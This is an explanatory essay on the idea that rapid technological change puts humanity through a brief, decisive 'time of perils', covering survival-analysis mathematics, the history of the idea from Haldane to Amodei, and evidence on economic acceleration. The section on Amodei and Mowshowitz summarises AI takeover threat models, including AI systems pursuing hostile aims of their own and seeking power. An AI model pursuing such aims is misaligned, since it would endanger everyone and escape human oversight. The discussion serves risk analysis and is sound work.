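# Catastrophe or utopia: the idea that rapid technological change puts humanity through a decisive transition

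## What the claim says and how risk over time is measured

Since the 1920s, some scientists, philosophers and technologists have argued that fast technological progress is taking humanity through a short, dangerous period that will end either in ruin without recovery or in a future far better than anything people have known. The astronomer Carl Sagan called this period the "time of perils".

The Oxford philosopher Toby Ord's *The Precipice* (2020) gives a full recent version of the claim. Ord argues that technology has for the first time given humanity the power to destroy itself, while humanity's wisdom "has grown only falteringly, if at all". He thinks this gap cannot last. Within the next few centuries, he expects humanity either to act decisively to protect itself or, in all likelihood, to permanently lose its long-term potential. In an interview with Andy Fitch for the blog of the *Los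 Angeles Review of Books*, he compared the period to a narrow ledge that humanity has to walk along, between a rising cliff and a drop. He believes no later period will be as dangerous.

This claim rests on six separate premises. Evidence for one is seldom evidence for the next, so it makes more sense to assess each premise separately than to accept or reject the whole claim.

1. Technological change is speeding up.
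2. The power to destroy is growing faster than the ability to control it.
3. The risk of an existential catastrophe is high now.
4. If humanity survives the present danger, the risk will fall and stay low.
5. The outcome, good or bad, will be extreme and will last.
6. The present is unusually decisive, so that what people do now matters more than what people do at most other times.

### Accepting some premises and rejecting others

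Someone can believe that change is speeding up without seeing any special danger in it, provided that vaccines, monitoring and law speed up too. The history of everyday risks supports this view. Ord told Fitch that life expectancy and wealth have kept growing for centuries despite the hazards of new technology. But he argues that humanity has lived through too few generations of technological progress to know how bad the rarest events can be.

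A dangerous period can also occur without acceleration. In *Existential Risk and Growth*, Trammell and Aschenbrenner (2024) modeled an economy in which technology grows at a constant rate, 2% a year in their worked example. Risk still rises at first, then falls as society grows richer and becomes willing to give up more consumption for safety.

The most important distinction for the argument as a whole is between high risk now and lower risk later. The philosopher David Thorstad (2022), in *Existential risk pessimism and the time of perils*, takes the high estimates of present risk as given and doubts that the risk will fall. If the chance of extinction is 20% in every century, humanity can expect to survive about four more centuries; at 0.1% a century, it can expect to survive nearly a thousand. High estimates of present risk are therefore hard to reconcile with great hopes for the future,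 unless something brings the risk down.

Falling risk does not guarantee a splendid outcome. In *Shaping humanity's longterm trajectory*, Ord sketches several futures, including one in which people live modestly alongside nature for a million years, about as long as a typical species lasts. Extinction is also permanent however unlikely it is, so someone who puts the risk at one in a thousand per century can agree that the stakes are extreme and lasting but deny that the present is dangerous.

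In this literature, "utopian" mainly refers to how good the future could be and how long it could last, rather than to a blueprint for a perfect society. Such a future would have no disease, poverty or injustice, and life would mostly be as good as today's best moments, for millions of years or longer. Ord multiplies how much better the average future century would be than this one by the number of such centuries, and thinks each of these numbers could quite possibly be a billion or more.

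A period's danger is also distinct from its influence on the future. Thorstad notes that the time of perils is related to a different hypothesis, the "hinge of history", which says that people now live at an especially influential time. A century could be dangerous for reasons nobody alive could affect, and a safe century could determine the institutions of all later ones. Ord claims both that the danger is unusually high and that this is the most important era of human history, but a critic can accept the first claim and dispute the second.

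The premises are not wholly independent. A good outcome can last only if the risk falls, because a civilisation that faces a constant risk of catastrophe will eventually suffer one.

### What counts as an existential catastrophe

*Existential Risks*, by the philosopher Nick Bostrom (2002), defines an existential risk as one whose bad outcome would either annihilate Earth-originating intelligent life or "permanently and drastically curtail its potential". Later writers have built on this definition. An existential catastrophe is the occurrence of such an outcome, meaning human extinction or the permanent and drastic loss of humanity's potential for a good future.

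The word "permanently" excludes from the definition horrible events from which humanity could eventually recover. Bostrom's examples are a world war fought with conventional weapons and a Nazi-style regime that lasts for ten years.

Besides extinction, the definition covers what Ord's book calls unrecoverable collapse and unrecoverable dystopia. In the first, civilisation falls and cannot rise again; Ord described to Fitch a ruined environment in which the survivors remain foragers for ever. In the second, civilisation survives in a terrible form that nobody can undo, for instance under a totalitarian regime that rules the whole world. Writers in this field use the term lock-in for any state of the world, good or bad, that becomes practically impossible to change.

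Greaves (2023), in *Concepts of existential catastrophe*, finds it not completely clear what an existential catastrophe is, and surveys several ways of defining it. One choice is whether to judge an event by its actual consequences or by its effect on humanity's prospects at the time. Suppose that a regime seizes the world and has only a 1% chance of ever falling, but then falls. Its rise was a catastrophe if we judge it by humanity's prospects at the time, but only an interruption if we judge it by the whole of later history. Quantitative estimates also differ in which events they count. Trammell and Aschenbrenner count extinction and any equally complete and permanent loss of human welfare, while Thorstad's basic model counts only extinction. Two estimates of "existential risk" may therefore cover somewhat different events.

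### Adding up risk over time

The tools for the sum come from survival analysis, a branch of statistics that began, according to *Is there a cap on longevity?* (2021), with John Graunt's life table of 1662. Its basic quantity is the hazard rate, which demographers call the force of mortality. Take the chance that the event happens within a short interval, given that it has not happened yet, divide by the length of the interval, and let the interval shrink towards nothing. In symbols, with T for the time at which the event happens:

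h(t) = limit, as Δt → 0, of P(t ≤ T < t + Δt, given T ≥ t) / Δt

*Survival Analysis Revisited* (2025) points out that the hazard rate is not a probability. It has a unit, such as "per year", and unlike a probability, it can be greater than one. A hazard rate of two per year makes sense for something expected to happen within about six months.

Cumulative risk is the hazard rate added up over time, or the area under the curve if one draws the rate on a graph:

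H(t) = the integral of h from 0 to t

To survive a century is to survive every short stretch of it in turn, so the chances multiply. The chance of getting through one short stretch is 1 − h·Δt, which for small numbers is almost exactly e^(−h·Δt). Multiplying powers of e means adding their exponents, and the probability of surviving to time t comes out as:

S(t) = e^(−H(t))

Take a hazard rate of 0.1% a year that never changes.

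| Time | Cumulative risk | Chance of survival |
|---|---|---|
| 100 years | 0.1 | about 90% |
| 1,000 years | 1 | about 37% |
| 10,000 years | 10 | about 1 in 22,000 |
| For ever | infinite | 0 |

At a yearly risk that most people would ignore, humanity is likely to avoid catastrophe for a century but almost certain to suffer one over a period as long as the history of farming. The table also shows why cumulative risk is not a probability. Over the first hundred years, cumulative risk is 0.1, while the chance of catastrophe is slightly lower, about 9.5%. After a thousand years, cumulative risk is 1, yet catastrophe is still far from certain.

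Thorstad measures risk per century, while Trammell and Aschenbrenner measure it per year, so comparing their figures requires converting the units. Thorstad's figure for a pessimist, 20% per century, equals a constant hazard rate of about 0.22% a year, roughly twice the rate in the table. His figure for an optimist, 0.1% per century, is about a hundred times lower than the table's rate.

### Why a long future needs a falling hazard rate

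The last row of the table holds for any constant rate above zero, not just 0.1%, because even a tiny rate adds up to infinity over unlimited time. Eubanks (2008), in *Survival Strategies*, makes the same point using yearly chances of survival and applies it to anything that can persist, from the data on a hard drive to a civilisation. If the yearly chance is constant and below one, the chance of lasting for ever is exactly zero. Lasting for ever is possible only if the yearly chance climbs towards one, which means that the hazard rate falls towards zero.

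The rate also has to fall fast enough. If it is 0.1% a year in the first century and halves every century after that, cumulative risk grows by 0.1, then 0.05, then 0.025 and so on. The total never exceeds 0.2, so the chance of surviving for ever is about 82%. If the rate instead falls to a half of its first value in the second century, a third in the third, a quarter in the fourth and so on, it still approaches zero, but cumulative risk grows without limit and catastrophe is certain to come eventually. For curves of this shape, Trammell and Aschenbrenner give the general rule that lasting survival is possible only if the rate falls in proportion to one over time raised to a power greater than one.

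Medical statisticians are familiar with the favourable case, in which cumulative risk stays finite and some share of patients never suffer the event. *Is there a cap on longevity?* gives the usual name for that share, the cure fraction. Believers in the time of perils are in effect claiming that civilisation has a cure fraction above zero. In Trammell and Aschenbrenner's worked example, the hazard rate is 0.1% a year today, rises for a while and then falls away, and the chance of never suffering a man-made existential catastrophe is about 65%. That corresponds to a cumulative risk of 0.43, the same as 430 years at today's rate followed by perfect safety.

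This shows that lasting survival is mathematically possible, but not that the hazard rate will in fact fall. Eubanks gives an example of how survival could last. Someone stores data on drives that each have an even chance of failing in any year, adds one drive every year, and replaces those that fail. The data then have about a 29% chance of lasting for ever. This result requires the drives to fail independently. If there is a fixed yearly chance of an event that destroys them all together, such as a giant comet striking the planet, the chance of the data lasting for ever is zero.

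Surviving for ever is a stricter test than most people care about. The slowly falling rate described above makes catastrophe certain eventually, yet it leaves about a 38% chance of getting through the first million years. Trammell and Aschenbrenner do not require literal eternity either. They exclude natural catastrophes, citing an estimate that the hazard rate from these is below one in 870,000 a year, so "survival" in their model means lasting until a natural catastrophe ends humanity. A more practical requirement is a hazard rate low enough to give a good chance of lasting as long as one hopes. An even chance of lasting a million years needs an average rate of about one in 1.4 million a year, some 1,400 times lower than the 0.1% in the table. If the present rate is anywhere near 0.1%, that is still an enormous fall, and the claim depends on the premise that risk will drop that far after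 the dangerous period.

### State risk and transition risk

Two hazard curves can have the same area under them but very different shapes, depending on where the danger comes from. *State vs. step risk*, a reference entry on the EA Forum, a discussion site for effective altruists, traces the distinction between state risks and step risks to Bostrom's book *Superintelligence*. A state risk builds up for as long as the world stays in a dangerous condition. For example, a large asteroid is more likely to hit the Earth by 2030 than by 2029, because there is another year in which it could happen. On a graph, a state risk is a plateau that continues until somebody finds a way to end the danger, in this case by learning to deflect asteroids.

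A transition risk, which Bostrom calls a step risk, comes from making a change. The entry's clearest example is the move to a world with advanced AI. Taking twice as long over that move does not generally double the danger. Plotted over time, the risk shows a spike rather than a plateau. The speed of progress therefore affects the two kinds of risk differently.

The two kinds of risk also end differently. A state risk lasts until people leave the dangerous condition or make it safer, while a transition risk ends once that particular step is over, which makes a time of perils look natural. But if new technologies keep bringing such steps, each about as dangerous as the last, the long-run chance of survival is as bad as under a constant rate of risk. Trammell and Aschenbrenner point to models of this sort, in which each new technology is another turn at Russian roulette.

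Technologies can carry both kinds of risk. Inventing nuclear weapons was a step, and living with the arsenals has been a state ever since. The risk from that state is man-made but ongoing, which weakens an inference in the EA Forum's entry: most existential risk is man-made, and man-made risks tend to come from transitions, so most existential risk is probably transition risk.

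## How the idea has been stated, from Haldane to Amodei

The early writers in this tradition did not hold all six premises. One of the first, the biochemist J. B. S. Haldane, thought humanity would get a second chance if it failed. The mathematician John von Neumann, who gave the most careful account of why the danger was growing, would not say whether it would ever end.

### Haldane and Russell on whether danger corrects itself

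In February 1923, Haldane read *Daedalus, or Science and the Future* to the Heretics, a Cambridge discussion society. The paper (Haldane, 1923) opens with two memories of the First World War. In the first, shell-bursts so dominate a battlefield that the soldiers look like their servants. In the second, guests at a dance in India watch a new star in the Milky Way, and Haldane wonders whether the inhabitants of a distant world have destroyed it with "a too successful experiment in induced radioactivity".

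He then asks whether anyone could stop scientific research. He thinks a sufficiently universal protest still could, but he does not expect one. He predicts that capitalists will protect research because it is profitable and that rival nations will not give up the advantages it brings, and he notes that the British Labour Party has included it in its programme. He concludes that progress will continue and change life profoundly, but he does not claim that it is getting faster.

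Haldane's argument that power can outrun control is about morals. He says most virtues are a mean between two extremes, so they depend on quantities. If the scale of human power changes, conduct that used to be good can become bad. Patriotism was admirable when armies were weak, but better weapons made it a menace. Resignation to an epidemic was a religious virtue until people understood hygiene, when it became negligence.

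But Haldane also thought that the danger tends to correct itself, because applied science magnifies injustices until ordinary people can no longer bear them and end them. In his view, modern weapons had already made war so terrible that governments formed the League of Nations, and another world war or two might persuade the majority to support a world state. If such a war instead wrecked the chance of world organisation, the next chance would probably come in a couple of thousand years, a delay he considered negligible on a geological scale. He thus rejects the premise that the outcome will last, so the collapse he describes would not be an existential catastrophe. He also leaves little room for the premise that the present is unusually decisive.

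The philosopher Bertrand Russell replied a year later in *Icarus, or The Future of Science* (1924). He doubts that people will correct the danger, because their instincts evolved for other conditions. He compares human rivalry to the appetite of domestic dogs, which overeat whenever they can because they descend from wolves that needed a fierce hunger to survive when food was hard to get. Industry has removed the scarcity that used to limit this rivalry. According to Russell, people used the extra output from science first to increase the population, then to live more comfortably, and finally to put more effort into war.

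Russell also argued that the telegraph, the railway and the popular press let a few leaders direct millions from the centre. Since almost all large organisations were national, nations were becoming more disciplined and obedient just as their weapons improved. Science helped the powerful carry out their purposes more fully, and he thought those purposes were mostly bad.

Haldane and Russell disagreed about whether people act in their own interest once the harm is great enough. Haldane expected them to, but Russell thought that hatred and rivalry lead people to mistake their interest, and that no invention could solve this. He wrote that physiologists might one day be able to inject every ruler with benevolence, but would only do so if they were already benevolent.

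Haldane and Russell also disagree about what would count as a good outcome. Haldane imagines France producing 60,000 children a year outside the womb by 1968, with selective breeding improving each generation. He admits some losses but considers the advantages enormous. Russell answers that scientists always imagine their reforms in the hands of people like themselves. In practice, he argues, officials would run the breeding and would probably produce a population that is easy to rule.

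Russell's one solid hope was that a single power, perhaps the United States, would dominate the world and gradually turn its rule into an orderly world government. That would permanently reduce the danger, but through tyranny. His only reason for expecting the tyranny to soften was that rulers without rivals would feel secure and grow less energetic. He was not sure this outcome was worth the tyranny, and in his last sentence he suggested that the collapse of civilisation might be better.

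A second world war did come, and governments responded by founding the United Nations, which is far from a world state. Haldane had hoped for a greater correction, though civilisation has survived the century since Russell wrote of his fears for it.

### Von Neumann's argument that the planet has run out of room

Von Neumann had worked on the atomic bomb and was a member of the US Atomic Energy Commission when *Fortune* published his essay *Can we survive technology?* in June 1955. Von Neumann (1955) attributes the crisis to the relation between technology and the size of the Earth, not to accidents or human error.

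In his account, the industrial revolution supplied more energy, better control of machines and people, and faster communications, each of which made the other two more effective. Human reaction times and habits fix the pace of most activities, so the extra speed went mainly into doing things on a larger scale in the same time rather than doing them sooner. States, firms and markets grew to match. For about 150 years, there was room for further territorial expansion and political integration, which absorbed the tensions that technology created.

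The Earth is finite, so this could not go on. Von Neumann thought the limit appeared first in war. By 1940 even the larger countries of continental Western Europe were too small to survive a major defeat, and only Russia was large enough to survive one. After 1945, aircraft and nuclear weapons made every country too small. He compared the nations of the near future to a country the size of Manhattan fighting with the weapons of 1900. An attacker could also win before the defender devised a countermeasure.

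Von Neumann spent much of the essay explaining why banning the dangerous technologies would fail. His central reason is that useful and harmful techniques are the same or closely related. Anyone who learns enough to improve the climate has also learned how to wage climatic war. The more useful a technique is, the more it can destabilise the world. He knew from experience how hard it is to keep military science secret, and thought it could be kept separate from open science for perhaps five years, whereas a ban would have to last indefinitely.

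A ban would also have to cover the whole world, because a country that broke it would gain an advantage over those that kept it. Any authority able to enforce it would need so much power and such wide acceptance that it could exist only after nations had settled their quarrels, so it could not be used to settle them. He also thought that people attached to industrial civilisation would agree to a ban only after the disasters it was meant to prevent had happened.

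Von Neumann preferred the abolition of war but did not rely on it, because the revulsion that followed the First World War had lasted barely twenty years. He thought people would instead have to make a long series of small, correct decisions, for which they would need "patience, flexibility, intelligence". A post on the forum LessWrong, *From a 1955 article written by von Neumann titled, "Can We Survive Technology?"*, repeats the blogger Scott Alexander's comment that this sounds like the smartest man in the world admitting he is not sure what to do.

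Von Neumann argues for three of the premises: technology is accelerating, its power is outgrowing the institutions meant to control it, and the present is dangerous. He does not claim that the danger will end. He writes that nobody can say when or how the crisis will end, and he expects the problems of later decades to be like those of the 1950s but more severe. He does not promise a utopia or mention extinction.

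His one ground for hope is that the human species has come through similar tests before, with varying amounts of trouble. This fits badly with the rest of the essay, where he argues that people passed the earlier tests of industrial technology while they still had room to expand, and that they have now lost that safety factor.

### How von Neumann's forecasts turned out

The essay looks ahead to 1980, but von Neumann did not tie all of its forecasts to that date. He expected almost free energy and control of the climate in "a few decades".

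| Forecast in 1955 | Date given | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| More coal and oil | Next two decades | Correct; output grew strongly, despite the oil shock of 1973 |
| Much better economics for fission reactors | After a decade of large-scale effort | Partly correct; nuclear plants supplied under a tenth of the world's electricity in 1980 |
| Energy as free as "the unmetered air" | A few decades | Wrong |
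| Computers in industrial control, logistics and planning | None | Correct |
| Large-scale intervention in the climate | Probably a few decades | Wrong as a forecast of deliberate control |
| A crisis far beyond all earlier patterns | By 1980 | Correct for the size of arsenals; no nuclear war occurred |
| War between the powers | Declined to predict | No direct war between the superpowers |

His forecasts were most accurate on computing and weapons, fields he had worked in. The world's nuclear stockpile grew from fewer than 3,000 warheads in 1955 to more than 50,000 in 1980, and France and China acquired nuclear weapons. But he did not say how to measure the "crisis", so it is hard to say whether a larger arsenal and no nuclear war confirms his forecast or counts against it.

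Von Neumann mentions that carbon dioxide from coal and oil may already have warmed the world by about one degree Fahrenheit, then moves on to deliberate schemes such as spreading dark material on ice. His forecast went wrong because the planet-wide change that came was the unintended warming he had mentioned only in passing. That warming supports his claim that human activity had begun to affect the whole globe, but it gives less support to his prediction that people would exploit climate control as soon as they had it. The United States did seed clouds over Southeast Asia during the Vietnam War, but in 1977 governments opened for signature a treaty that at least partly prohibited hostile modification of the environment, while the weapons were still weak.

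### Boulding, Platt and Sagan give the danger an end

Von Neumann described a crisis but not what might come after it. The economist Kenneth Boulding did both in *The Meaning of the Twentieth Century* (1964), subtitled *The Great Transition*. Boulding thought that humanity had already made one great transition, from small foraging and farming groups to civilisation, with its cities and armies. He thought science was now carrying humanity through a second, to what he called post-civilisation, in which people could live without the war and poverty that had accompanied every civilisation so far.

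Boulding described three traps on the way to post-civilisation. War could destroy the societies making the transition, population growth could consume their gains, and they could use up their concentrated fuels and ores before learning to live without them. He argues that change is exceptionally fast and that a much better condition is possible, but he comes closer to assuming that post-civilisation would be stable. Avoiding the three traps would get humanity there, but would not stop later inventions from creating new traps.

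The biophysicist John Platt tried to close that gap in *What We Must Do*, an article in *Science* in 1969. Platt pointed out that travel, communications and weapons had improved enormously within a century, and argued that many of these changes were approaching natural limits. Weapons that can already destroy everything, for example, cannot become much more destructive. If people learned to manage these powers in the next few years, the institutions they built might last for generations. Platt's optimism about life after the transition therefore depends on progress slowing down, at least in the areas that matter. He wanted governments to mobilise scientists for the task on the scale of a war.

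Platt was also one of the first to put a number on the danger. He wrote that repeated confrontations between nuclear powers might leave people only an even chance of living until 1980 or 1990. That corresponds to an annual risk of between 3% and 6%, though of nuclear war rather than existential catastrophe. The world survived past both dates, but this is only weak evidence that Platt was wrong, since he gave it an even chance.

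Carl Sagan's *Pale Blue Dot* (1994) put the idea in the form that later writers took up. Sagan imagines the same sequence on many planets: life evolves, intelligent beings appear, and they discover science, which lets them save and take lives on an unprecedented scale. Some civilisations limit what may be done and pass safely through the "time of perils", while others are less lucky or less prudent and perish.

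In Sagan's account, Haldane's exploding star has become a general theory of civilisations, but Sagan had no more examples than Haldane did. Nobody has observed a civilisation that survived the transition or one that failed. Sagan claims that power can exceed wisdom and that the danger can end, but he gives little reason to believe the second claim beyond the thought that prudent societies would learn restraint. He knew that restraint would be difficult. He worried, for instance, that anyone able to push an asteroid away from the Earth could also push one towards it. Von Neumann had made the same general point about useful and harmful techniques.

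### Joy's proposal to give up some research

Bill Joy, a co-founder of the computer company Sun Microsystems, quoted Sagan's passage in *Why the Future Doesn't Need Us*, an essay for *Wired* in April 2000. Joy worried most about genetic engineering, nanotechnology and robotics. Nuclear weapons require rare materials and large installations, so for decades only states could make them. The new technologies might require little more than knowledge, and their products might copy themselves. A small group, or even one person, could then do damage that previously only a government could do.

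Joy concluded from this that the only realistic course was relinquishment. He argued that people should limit their pursuit of certain kinds of knowledge in order to stop developing the technologies that are too dangerous. His precedent was biological weapons, where the United States gave up its offensive programme in 1969 and a 1972 treaty extended the ban to other countries.

The main objection is the one von Neumann had made 45 years earlier. The knowledge needed to engineer a dangerous virus is largely the knowledge needed to make a vaccine, so a ban broad enough to remove the danger would also prevent the cures. The inventor Ray Kurzweil, whose forecasts had first alarmed Joy, added that a broad ban would take a totalitarian state to enforce and would drive the work underground, where the least responsible people would do it. He accepted only narrow limits on particular applications.

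Joy's own precedent lends this objection some support, since the Soviet Union signed the 1972 treaty and then secretly ran the largest biological weapons programme in history. But the treaty did commit most countries to staying out of a field of weapons research while ordinary biology continued, and von Neumann had not thought that much separation possible. The objection is therefore much stronger against giving up a whole field of knowledge than against giving up particular uses of it.

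### How Bostrom and Ord turned the theme into a field of study

Earlier writers had mostly asked whether technology as such was good or bad. In his 2002 paper, Bostrom asked which particular events could cause an existential catastrophe and how likely each was. Besides sudden extinction, he included futures in which people survive but never develop further, a narrow group or a single mind shapes everything, or civilisation flourishes for a time while slowly losing whatever made it valuable. Because one definition covered them all, a researcher could compare a pandemic with a world dictatorship.

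Bostrom also gave two reasons why ordinary methods of control might fail even if people behaved sensibly. Societies usually learn about hazards by trial and error, but an existential catastrophe would leave no chance to learn from the error. Protection against such risks also benefits every country and all later generations, so any one country has too little incentive to pay for it. Neither reason relies on Russell's low opinion of human motives. Bostrom proposed a rule of maximising the probability of an acceptable outcome, meaning any outcome that avoids existential catastrophe.

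In *The Precipice*, Ord combined Bostrom's concepts with Sagan's story. He argues, much as Sagan did, that wisdom has lagged behind power, but he dates the start of the dangerous period to the first atomic test in July 1945 and gives probabilities, including a one-in-six chance of existential catastrophe in the next hundred years. He calls the safe state after this period "existential security" and treats reaching it as a task that people have to carry out deliberately. Ord was the first in this line of writers to defend nearly all the premises together, which also gives critics much clearer claims to dispute than Sagan's parable did.

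### Amodei's two essays

Dario Amodei, chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, wrote about the good outcome first. *Machines of Loving Grace* (October 2024) predicts that powerful AI could compress the next 50 to 100 years of progress in biology and medicine into five or ten, and describes similar hopes for mental health, poverty, peace and the meaning of work. UIC Law Library's *Navigating the Anthropic CEO's Technological Adolescence* likens the essay to a travel brochure. Amodei's essay mostly assumes that people have already dealt with the dangers.

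The companion essay, *The Adolescence of Technology* (Amodei 2026), is about those dangers. It opens with a scene from the film of Sagan's novel *Contact*, in which an astronomer says she would ask an alien civilisation how it survived its "technological adolescence" without destroying itself. Amodei thinks humanity is now entering the same transition, which he calls "both turbulent and inevitable".

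By powerful AI he means systems that are more capable than Nobel Prize winners in most relevant fields, work on their own for days or weeks, run as millions of copies and act at roughly ten to a hundred times human speed. His short name for this is "a country of geniuses in a datacenter". He asks the reader to imagine 50 million such geniuses appearing in about 2027, and to consider what a national security adviser would worry about:

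- The AI systems might have hostile aims of their own and try to dominate the world.
- Terrorists or other destructive people might use obedient systems to cause far more harm than they could alone.
- A dictator or a company might use the systems to seize decisive power.
- Even peaceful systems might cause mass unemployment or concentrate wealth to an extreme degree.
- The flood of new technologies might destabilise the world in ways nobody has foreseen.

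This is a wider list than Bostrom's, since people could recover from mass unemployment.

Amodei makes the fullest argument for acceleration. By January 2026, AI systems were writing much of the code at Anthropic, which sped up work on their successors. Three years earlier, they could barely write a line. He thought one generation of AI might be building the next without human help within a year or two. If he is right, von Neumann's account needs correcting. Von Neumann took human reaction times as fixed, so faster machines mainly enlarged the area they affected. Machines that also make the decisions would shorten the time available, though Amodei allows that the physical world may hold them back.

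Amodei rejects the argument that training will inevitably make AI systems seek power, because it relies on a simple theory of their motives that the behaviour of real systems has not supported. He argues instead that developers cannot fully predict or control what they train, that some of the resulting strange behaviour will be persistent and destructive, and that it can do more damage in more capable systems. He gives no figure for the risk, but says the odds are good if people act decisively and carefully.

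Of his premises, Amodei argues least for the claim that the danger would then end, and the metaphor of adolescence makes that claim easy to overlook. We know that adolescents normally grow up because we have seen many do so, but we have never seen a civilisation get through its technological adolescence. The astronomer's question in the film assumes that the aliens did. Amodei writes of "a hugely better world" after the transition, but his account of the five risks doesn't show why a world with still more powerful AI would be safer.

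In *On the Adolescence of Technology*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz (2026) agrees with another critic, Ryan Greenblatt, that Amodei writes as though progress would more or less stop once the country of geniuses exists. He argues that those geniuses would start building something smarter, and that the hardest part of the transition would still lie ahead. He also thinks Amodei caricatures people who are more worried than Amodei is, because the argument that AI would seek power depends on power being useful for almost any goal, not on a machine with one narrow obsession. Although Mowshowitz is more worried than Amodei, he expects slower progress and puts the chance of powerful AI by the end of 2027 below 10%.

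Others paid more attention to Amodei's advice. Kahn (2026), in *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei's 20,000-word essay on how AI 'will test' humanity*, recommended the essay to readers of *Fortune* more for its remedies than for its warnings. Amodei wants companies to act voluntarily and governments to pass limited laws, then stronger ones if the evidence of danger grows. Lawfare noted that he wants to spare small developers and that he approves of two American state laws with provisions that apply only to companies with more than $500 million in annual revenue.

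### What "inevitable" means

Amodei says the transition is inevitable but its outcome is not. He calls the belief that doom is inevitable false and self-fulfilling. Tax Research UK, a British blog on political economy, objects that the outcome is "politically chosen" and not predetermined by technology, but Amodei agrees with this. The dispute is over whether anyone could refuse or delay the transition.

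He gives competition as the reason nobody can. Mowshowitz reports that he says flatly that others will go ahead regardless, and criticises him for using this to rule out most possible responses while committing his own company to the race. Quartz draws a bleaker thesis from the essay, that the prize is so valuable that nobody in the race can be trusted to slow it down. Haldane made the same argument about capitalism and rival nations, where this one concerns a single industry.

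The argument from competition is a good one against one company stopping alone, since its rivals would probably carry on, but it does not rule out all of them stopping together. To rule that out, Amodei would need something like von Neumann's further claim that no authority could enforce a worldwide ban unless nations had already settled their differences. Like the belief in doom, the belief that a race is inevitable can be self-fulfilling, especially when the head of a leading competitor holds it. Even Haldane, who expected research to continue, thought a universal protest could end it.

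Amodei sees "a decent chance" that much more significant action will eventually be warranted, once there is stronger evidence of imminent and concrete danger. Mowshowitz worries, when discussing biological attacks, that people relax each time nothing happens and learn only afterwards that they went too far. People may also be able to choose the speed of the transition even if they can't avoid it, and in September 2026 Amodei proposed that the industry coordinate on its pace.

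## Whether technological change is speeding up

People who believe that technological change is speeding up may mean that economic growth is fast by historical standards, that it is still getting faster, or that it will soon jump to a much higher rate. Growth is certainly fast, but for the economy as a whole it seems to have stopped accelerating some decades ago. The case for a coming jump rests almost entirely on AI. Most of the long-run evidence concerns economic output, because nobody has a direct measure of technology that goes back thousands of years.

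### Growth is too fast to last

In *Are we living at the hinge of history?* (2020), the philosopher William MacAskill puts world economic growth at about 3.5% a year and uses an argument from the economist Robin Hanson to show that even a slower rate could not continue for long. If output grew by 2% a year for 10,000 years, it would reach about 10^86 times its present size. Even if people had taken over the whole galaxy by then, every atom in it would have to yield about 10^19 times today's world output.

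MacAskill notes that the American economy grew by about 50% in twenty years without consuming more energy, so one might object that economic value does not have to use up matter or energy. But the argument already allows for far greater gains in efficiency. For 2% growth to last, a single atom would eventually have to support ten billion billion economies of today's size.

Faster growth would have to end sooner. The economy would grow by the same impossible factor in about 5,800 years at 3.5% a year, and in about 750 years at 30% a year.

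This arithmetic shows that the present growth rate belongs to a short and unusual stretch of history, which MacAskill considers the strongest reason for thinking that people now are unusually influential. It doesn't show when or how growth will slow. Growth could fade over the next century, continue for another thousand years, or multiply tenfold and then stop. The end of growth doesn't have to be a catastrophe, since an economy can level off.

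### Ten thousand years of acceleration

The best case for continuing acceleration comes from the very long run. In *On the probability distribution of long-term changes in the growth rate* (2020), David Roodman of Open Philanthropy, a grant-making foundation, fits an equation to estimates of world output since 10,000 BCE. Without its random part and a term for depreciation, it reads:

growth rate of y = s · y^B

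Here y is world output, s is a constant, and B measures how strongly growth depends on the size of the economy. If B is zero, output grows exponentially, at a constant rate. If B is above zero, a bigger economy grows faster. Roodman's preferred estimate is 0.55, so each doubling of output multiplies the growth rate by 2^0.55, or about 1.46, and takes about 68% as long as the doubling before it. Infinitely many doublings then take a finite total time, just as 1 + ½ + ¼ and so on never exceeds 2. Output on the curve therefore becomes infinite on a definite date.

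In 1960, the cyberneticist Heinz von Foerster and two colleagues fitted a curve of this kind to 2,000 years of world population. They announced, apparently in jest, that population would become infinite on Friday 13 November 2026. Population growth instead peaked at 2.1% a year in 1968 and has since halved, according to Roodman's *Modeling the Human Trajectory* (2020).

But the curve has a reasonable theory behind it. A larger population contains more inventors, and one person's idea can help everybody at once. Better farming fed more people, who had more ideas, and the cycle repeated. Roodman points out that standard economic models produce steady growth only if the economist assumes that some factor, such as population or technology, grows at a fixed rate. When every factor responds to output, growth almost never stays steady.

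Roodman hoped that adding random shocks, such as plagues, to the model would make infinite output possible but not inevitable. The shocks greatly change when the economy takes off, which happens before 3000 BCE in one simulated history and has not happened by 5000 CE in others. But starting from 2019, the chance that output never becomes infinite is about one in 10^69, and the median date at which it does is 2047. He doesn't take this literally, since infinite output is physically impossible. He concludes that a system whose growth rises with its size is unstable. It might grow enormously, most plausibly through AI, or it might collapse, for instance by exhausting a resource it depends on.

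The curve calls for caution for two reasons. First, its early figures are uncertain. Most are population estimates multiplied by a subsistence income of about $400 a year, and Colin McEvedy and Richard Jones, whose population figures many researchers use, wrote that they "haven't just pulled numbers out of the sky. Well, not often." Second, because the figures are calculated this way, most of the curve's length records population growth, which has slowed since the 1960s.

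The other reason comes from Roodman's own check, in which he fitted the model to the data up to each date and tested how well it predicted the next figure. Output in 1820, 1870 and 1913 was above the 90th percentile of the predictions, while all four figures since 1990 were low relative to them. A curve that reaches infinity in 2047 implies growth of more than 6% a year in 2019, but output only doubled between 2000 and 2019, so growth averaged about 3.7% a year.

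### Hanson's growth modes

Hanson offers a different reading of much the same history. In *Long-Term Growth As A Sequence of Exponential Modes* (1998), he describes a few long periods of steady growth, separated by transitions to a faster rate. His preferred model has three:

| Growth mode | Became dominant | Time for output to double |
|---|---|---|
| Hunting | About 2 million BCE | 224,000 years |
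| Farming | About 4900 BCE | 909 years |
| Industry | About 2020 | 6.3 years |

The date for industry is late because the changeover was very gradual, and the old mode still accounted for much of the economy at the end of the 20th century. Each mode grows more than a hundred times faster than the one before. If a fourth mode brings a similar increase in the growth rate, the world economy will double every one to three weeks.

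Hanson bases his forecast on only three ratios, one of which compares the spread of early humans with the growth of animal brains. When he used the earlier human growth modes to estimate when the next one would arrive, he got 1976 and 1996, and both dates had passed when he revised the paper in 2000. The economy has also shown no sign of moving towards a doubling time of six years. His other model, in which the current mode doubles output every 15 years, fitted the historical data slightly worse but has matched growth since then better.

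Still, Hanson's general account fits Roodman's anomalies better than Roodman's smooth curve does. A sequence of growth modes would produce a sudden break in the 19th century followed by fairly steady growth. On this view, the absence of acceleration today is normal and is little evidence about whether another jump is coming.

### Why growth may be slowing

In the richest countries, growth has if anything slowed. The economist Robert Gordon, whom MacAskill cites on this point, argues that electricity, the internal combustion engine and modern sanitation transformed American life in ways that can happen only once. By his figures, better technology and organisation raised American output roughly three times as fast between 1920 and 1970 as they have since. Computers revived this kind of growth in the 1990s, but only for about a decade.

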